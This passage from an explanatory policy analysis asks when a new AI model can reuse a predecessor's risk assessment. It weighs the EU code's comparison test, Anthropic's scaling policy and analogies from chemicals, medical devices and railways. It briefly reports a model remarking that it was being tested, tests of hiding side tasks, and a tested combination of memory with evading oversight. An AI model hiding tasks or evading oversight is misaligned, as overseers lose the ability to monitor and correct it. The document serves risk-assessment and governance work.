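After listing the changes, testing the worrying combinations and retesting the old safeguards, a developer must decide whether the predecessor's assessment can still support a release. The European code has a formal test for this, and Anthropic has its own rules for when a new model needs a new analysis. Neither accepts the additive claim, but both could let a dangerous combination through.

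### The European test

The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared. The code came out on 10 July 2025, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter.

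An appendix to the safety chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer decides this separately for each severe risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The European Commission sets three conditions for the reference model:

- The developer has assessed it in full, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the code came out qualifies without this.
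- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After a search for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
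- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to expect such a rise.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

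If a model passes the comparison for a risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk or have to give independent researchers free access to study the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates otherwise due every six months. The developer still has to search for risks before release and justify the comparison in its report.

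### Why this is not a sum

The European test requires the developer to show that the new model is no stronger than the old one in any way that matters. The test doesn't involve adding increments, so it avoids the problem of interactions.

Suppose the reference model finds a usable flaw 40 percent of the time and completes a break-in unattended 5 percent of the time. The new model finds a flaw 30 percent of the time and completes a break-in 4 percent of the time. If the list of relevant abilities is complete, and being better at one never makes a break-in less likely, the new model cannot be more dangerous than the reference model. This is true whether the effects of the abilities add, multiply or depend on a threshold.

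The invented company's second model would fail all three conditions. It can work for two days instead of half an hour, which is a known difference and would show up on any benchmark of long tasks. It also makes a materially different scenario possible, a break-in without a skilled attacker.

The argument works only if the developer compares the new model with a single reference model. Suppose one accepted model finds flaws 90 percent of the time but completes the rest of a break-in unattended only 2 percent of the time. Another finds flaws 2 percent of the time and completes the rest 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, their attacks succeed 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time. A new model that only matches the first at finding flaws and the second at completing the rest succeeds 54 percent of the time.

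The European test requires one reference model for each risk, which prevents this mistake within a single risk. But a developer may use different reference models for different risks. If it assesses flaw-finding only under cyberattacks and unattended work only under loss of control, it could still compare the two capabilities separately and leave out their combination.

### Whether light benchmarks would catch a combination

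Light benchmarks are better at flagging possible danger than at measuring it. The gains Irregular measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did not predict Astra's success on AISI's hardest network, but they were large enough that Astra would have failed the European test and required a full assessment.

The alarm can fail when the gains are small and spread over many steps. Suppose a harm takes five independent steps, and a separate 100-question benchmark measures each one. The old model scores 50 percent on all five, and the new model is truly 5 points better at each. The standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so the developer could easily dismiss a 5-point rise as noise. But the chance of completing all five steps has risen by 61 percent, from 3.1 to 5.0 percent.

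That increase would stay below 10 percent only if each score rose by no more than about 1 point, and detecting so small a change would take around 20,000 questions per benchmark. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number, but probably not enough to make the benchmark lightweight.

A benchmark that is too easy cannot show that a new model is more capable than its predecessor, because the new model cannot beat a perfect score. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude tests this easy, but the developer has to notice such tests and replace them.

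Benchmarks run on the model alone also miss new affordances. Claude Sonnet 5 did poorly in Booz Allen's tests until the testers put it in an attack scaffold. The third condition covers differences in affordances, but only when the developer knows about them and can foresee the harm.

The first condition depends on foresight too. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer with no such list could honestly say that it foresees no new scenario. But the code requires developers to write scenarios for each risk, and an assessor can check whether any scenario combines a new ability with an old one.

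An easy improvement would be to include at least one long task that requires using the abilities together. If a model had improved slightly at all five steps, the combined effect could then appear in the results.

### Anthropic's rules for updates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

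Anthropic had already refined its approach to individual models in version 3.3, in May. The rule for released models still depends on how capable a model is overall. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor but has new tools would not clearly require an analysis, even if the tools completed a dangerous combination of capabilities. The rule also covers only the risks of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic reports cyber tests in its system cards, but a cyber risk alone does not clearly trigger the rule.

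The European code is stricter about affordances. Access to more tools, more computing power when the model runs, or a change in how customers use the model can each require an updated report if the change materially undermines the original justification. A developer making such a change deliberately has to finish the new assessment before release.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, shows how much a developer can carry over from an earlier assessment. Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 but was less capable overall than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

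| Risk | What Anthropic did for Sonnet 5 | What it carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Novel biological weapons | Automated tests, without uplift trials or expert red teaming | The conclusion for Opus 4.8, that it gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons |
| Automated AI research | Automated tests, without a new staff survey | The conclusion for Mythos 5, that it was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers |
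| Misalignment | A behavioural audit, monitoring of internal use and tests of hidden side tasks | The existing rating of "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |

On AI research, Anthropic argues that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". This is the same kind of reasoning as the European test. Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every test, so the argument is sound if the tests cover the right abilities. Opus 4.7 could not have provided the same bound because Sonnet 5, though weaker on four of the five tasks, was better at writing a compiler, with a pass rate of 76 percent against 70.

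The biology comparison is looser because Anthropic found Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 rather than weaker. In one evaluation, models predicted whether altered virus shells would package correctly, and Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models under several conditions. Under the European test, Anthropic would have to argue that this gain was too small to matter.

A limit on a model's capabilities also doesn't show how it tends to behave. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, and more likely to remark that it was being tested. The company therefore needed separate evidence on misalignment, and cited Sonnet 5's near-zero success at hiding side tasks and the absence of significantly more worrying behaviour.

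Cyber safeguards also complicate the comparison. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are weaker than Mythos 5's, because it judged Sonnet 5 much less capable than Mythos 5. A less capable model can still pose more risk if its safeguards are weaker, so Mythos 5 cannot serve as the upper limit for cyber risk.

The conclusion also depends on which earlier models the new one is compared with. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, but found no significant increase over the level it had already reported for its models as a whole. A customer moving from Sonnet 4.6 might care about the comparison with earlier Sonnet models, while the public might care about the comparison with Anthropic's models as a whole.

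Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

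### Chemicals, medical devices and trains

Toxicologists have long faced a similar decision, because they often have to judge a mixture when they have tested only its ingredients. When the chemicals harm the body in the same way, a common default is to divide each chemical's dose by the dose considered safe for it and add the results. A total above 1 raises concern. Two chemicals, each at 0.6 of its safe dose, total 1.2, so the mixture raises concern even though neither chemical would alone.

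This method adds doses, whereas the additive claim adds risks. If neither chemical has an effect alone, adding their risks gives zero, even if the combined dose is harmful. The additive claim likewise gives zero when a harm requires two abilities together. Even the toxicologists' simple default is therefore more cautious than the additive claim.

Toxicologists also have some idea how often this kind of addition fails. In a 2014 review, Nina Cedergreen counted mixtures that were at least twice as potent as it predicts. They made up about 7 percent of 194 pesticide pairs and 26 percent of 136 pairs of antifouling chemicals, which keep organisms from growing on ships. Nobody has a comparable count for AI abilities. The analogy is also weak because chemicals that act in the same way can replace one another, while finding flaws and working unattended are different steps of one attack.

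In the United States, a company can get many medical devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration does not let a company take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. Comparing a new AI model with two reference models is a similar mistake.

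Many early predicates were on sale before the system began in 1976, so they never went through such a review. The European code has a similar weakness, because a model from before July 2025 can be a reference model without a full assessment under the code. A comparison can also miss a danger in the new design. DePuy's ASR hip implant reached American patients through this route without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing early.

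The device rules fit AI badly. A hip implant has one intended use, but a general-purpose model has so many that two models with the same stated use could enable very different harms.

French railways use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the existing systems it resembles. Engineers therefore have to estimate the new system's total risk, including the risk from interactions between its parts. The principle also stops safety from getting worse from one generation to the next.

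Railways have long accident records for the old system, but AI developers have no such records for the worst harms. The word "globally" also allows an improvement in one place to offset a decline in another. Fewer fraud cases should not excuse a higher chance of a pandemic, and the European code avoids this trade-off by requiring each risk, as well as the total, to be acceptable.

### What to assume about combinations nobody tested

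A developer cannot test every combination, so it needs a rule for those it leaves untested. The table applies four rules to two earlier examples. In one, a new model improves at both steps of a break-in. In the other, the harm needs two abilities, and neither has any effect alone.

| Rule | Improvement at both steps (true risk 54%) | Both abilities needed (true risk 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the risks add | 30.8% | 0% |
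| Double the sum as a margin | 61.6% | 0% |
| Assume the worst the evidence allows | 60% | 100% |
| Reassess in full | About 54% | About 50% |

A developer can reasonably assume that risks add when two capabilities lead to separate harms or provide alternative routes to the same harm, but should have to give a reason for believing that a particular pair of capabilities fits one of these cases.

The size of a safety margin should be based on evidence. The European code requires a margin in every decision about whether a risk is acceptable, and lists "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things to take into account. A developer could therefore record, for every combination it tests, the sum it would have predicted and the result it measured. If the true risk never exceeded twice the sum in 12 tests, doubling the sum would be a defensible starting point, though the chance that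 the next combination exceeds that limit could still be as high as 22 percent.

Doubling also adds nothing when the sum is zero, so the margin needs a fixed minimum. The margin must cover all the untested combinations together, not each one separately.

An attack cannot succeed more often than its least likely step, so the worst-case figure is 60 percent. If the evidence sets no limit, the developer has to assume that the harm will happen, which would block almost any release. But a bottleneck that the new model does not ease often provides a limit. For example, if making a pathogen also requires laboratory skill that only 1 percent of potential attackers have, and the model does not supply that skill, no combination of the other abilities can raise the success rate above 1 percent.

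A full reassessment is the only rule that gives roughly the right answer in both columns, but it takes the most work. It makes sense to look for an untouched bottleneck first, which takes only some reading, and then test the combinations that have none.

### How much to reuse

Developers have good reason to reuse old assessments. Full testing is slow and expensive, and specialists who repeat last month's biology tests cannot spend that time on a new combination. The code's opening principles say that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Months of use by millions of people also provide evidence about a predecessor that no test before release can match.

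However, the words "still appropriate" do not settle when a developer can rely on an old model's test results for a new model. A result can be accurate for the old model but give the developer little information about the new one. The code's more detailed rule refers to the model's own previous assessments, so it applies most clearly when a developer reassesses the same model. For a different model, the developer would usually need the "similarly safe or safer" test.

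The case for reassessment starts from the fact that people use a whole system rather than separate abilities. In their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, researchers at the University of York build a safety case around the whole AI system in the setting where people use it. An assessor who follows their approach would not infer a successor's safety from separate verdicts on its parts.

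Repeated comparisons can also let risk creep upward. If a company allows each release to be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). At the rate Anthropic released models in the second half of 2026, ten releases would take about a year. Each release would comply with the rule, even though nobody had decided to accept the total increase. Raman and colleagues warn about this kind of drift, as do GovAI's Alaga and Chen.

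The remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If the company compares all ten releases with the original model, the tenth can be at most 10 percent riskier than that model. An absolute limit, such as a maximum probability per year, also works and does not depend on the original model having been safe.

The European code offers some protection by requiring a reference model to have gone through a full assessment, unless it predates the code. Read strictly, this prevents a model that skipped parts of the assessment because of a comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. Anthropic's policy also helps, by requiring the company to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat and to acknowledge significant risks even when rival models pose similar ones. If the company relies heavily on that comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,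 a separate oversight body, must approve.

Developers can safely reuse evidence about things that have not changed, but they should reassess the risk of the whole model each time. A flaw-finding score from March may still be correct in September, even if the model's new capabilities mean that flaw-finding is no longer an acceptable risk.

### Building the claim

Lee and colleagues provide two templates for developers. Their marginal-risk pattern supports the claim that a system is at least as safe as a chosen comparator. The developer explains why the comparator is suitable, checks that both systems face the same tasks in the same setting, and shows that any increase in risk is below a preset limit. Their continuous-evolution pattern supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. It relies on a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version,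 and safety measurements that must stay within agreed bounds.

The patterns place the burden of proof differently. In the continuous-evolution pattern, the comparison succeeds if safety shows no statistically significant decline, and a small test makes this easy to achieve. Suppose the old version completes a harmful task in 2 of 50 runs and the new version in 6 of 50. The difference is not significant, although the observed rate has tripled and the true rise could be as large as 18 percentage points.

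The marginal-risk pattern is safer because the developer has to rule out an unacceptable rise in risk, not just fail to find one. If the limit is a rise of 5 percentage points and both versions succeed 4 percent of the time, ruling it out takes about 120 runs of each version. A developer using the continuous-evolution pattern should adopt the same requirement.

Lee and colleagues also suggest combining patterns as modules that developers can update independently. This makes record-keeping easier, but it could bring back the additive claim. A team might update the autonomy module and leave the cyber skill module unchanged, and neither would cover the combination. The safety case needs a separate module for combinations, which the developer reopens whenever any other module changes.

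Their case study is a better model for the comparison itself. A government office tested a process in which an AI system replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. The claim was that a person and the AI together did at least as well as two people. Testing the AI alone would not have settled this, because it would not have shown how the remaining reviewer would work with the AI.

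A developer can use the following table to decide what to do with each risk. If more than one row applies, the strictest one takes precedence.

| What the developer has found | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new model is no stronger than one fully assessed model in any relevant way, and its affordances, safeguards and propensities are no worse | Keep the old conclusion, and check it with at least one long task |
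| A new ability leads only to a separate harm | Assess that harm and add it |
| A new ability affects an old pathway, but an untouched bottleneck keeps the risk below the limit | Use the bottleneck as the upper limit, and record it for the next release |
| A combination could remove the last bottleneck | Test the combination end to end and use the result |
| The developer cannot test such a combination in time | Assume the worst the evidence allows, then restrict access or affordances, or delay |
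| A new ability undermines an old safeguard | Reassess the old risk with the new model |
| The predecessor's assessment turns out to be wrong | Stop using it as a baseline, and reassess both models |
| The total risk since the last full assessment is near the fixed limit | Carry out a full assessment |

For the photo-reading assistant, a defensible claim might read like this, with invented results:

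> The new assistant, in the version sold to business customers, stays below the risk limits that the company set in January, before it released the previous assistant, and has not changed since. The company has carried over its earlier result on sabotaging infrastructure, because neither assistant can reach physical systems. It also carried over its result on writing malicious code, after repeating 400 of the original tasks and ruling out a rise of more than 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. It retested refusals and monitoring with the new assistant, and tested three combinations end to end: locating photographs with web search and many copies, reading photographs with knowledge of biology, and memory with evading oversight. The first exceeded the limit with 10,000 copies but not with 20, so customers can run at most 20. Assessors reviewed the remaining pairs on paper but did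 not test them. For these, the company allows for a risk of three times the sum of the separate estimates, or 1 in 10 million per year if that is larger. In its 12 earlier tests of combinations, the measured risk was never more than 2.4 times the sum. The total is still below the limit with this margin included. This claim expires in six months, or sooner if the company raises the limit on copies, a customer connects the assistant to machinery, the monitoring fails, or a new test shows that one of these results was wrong.
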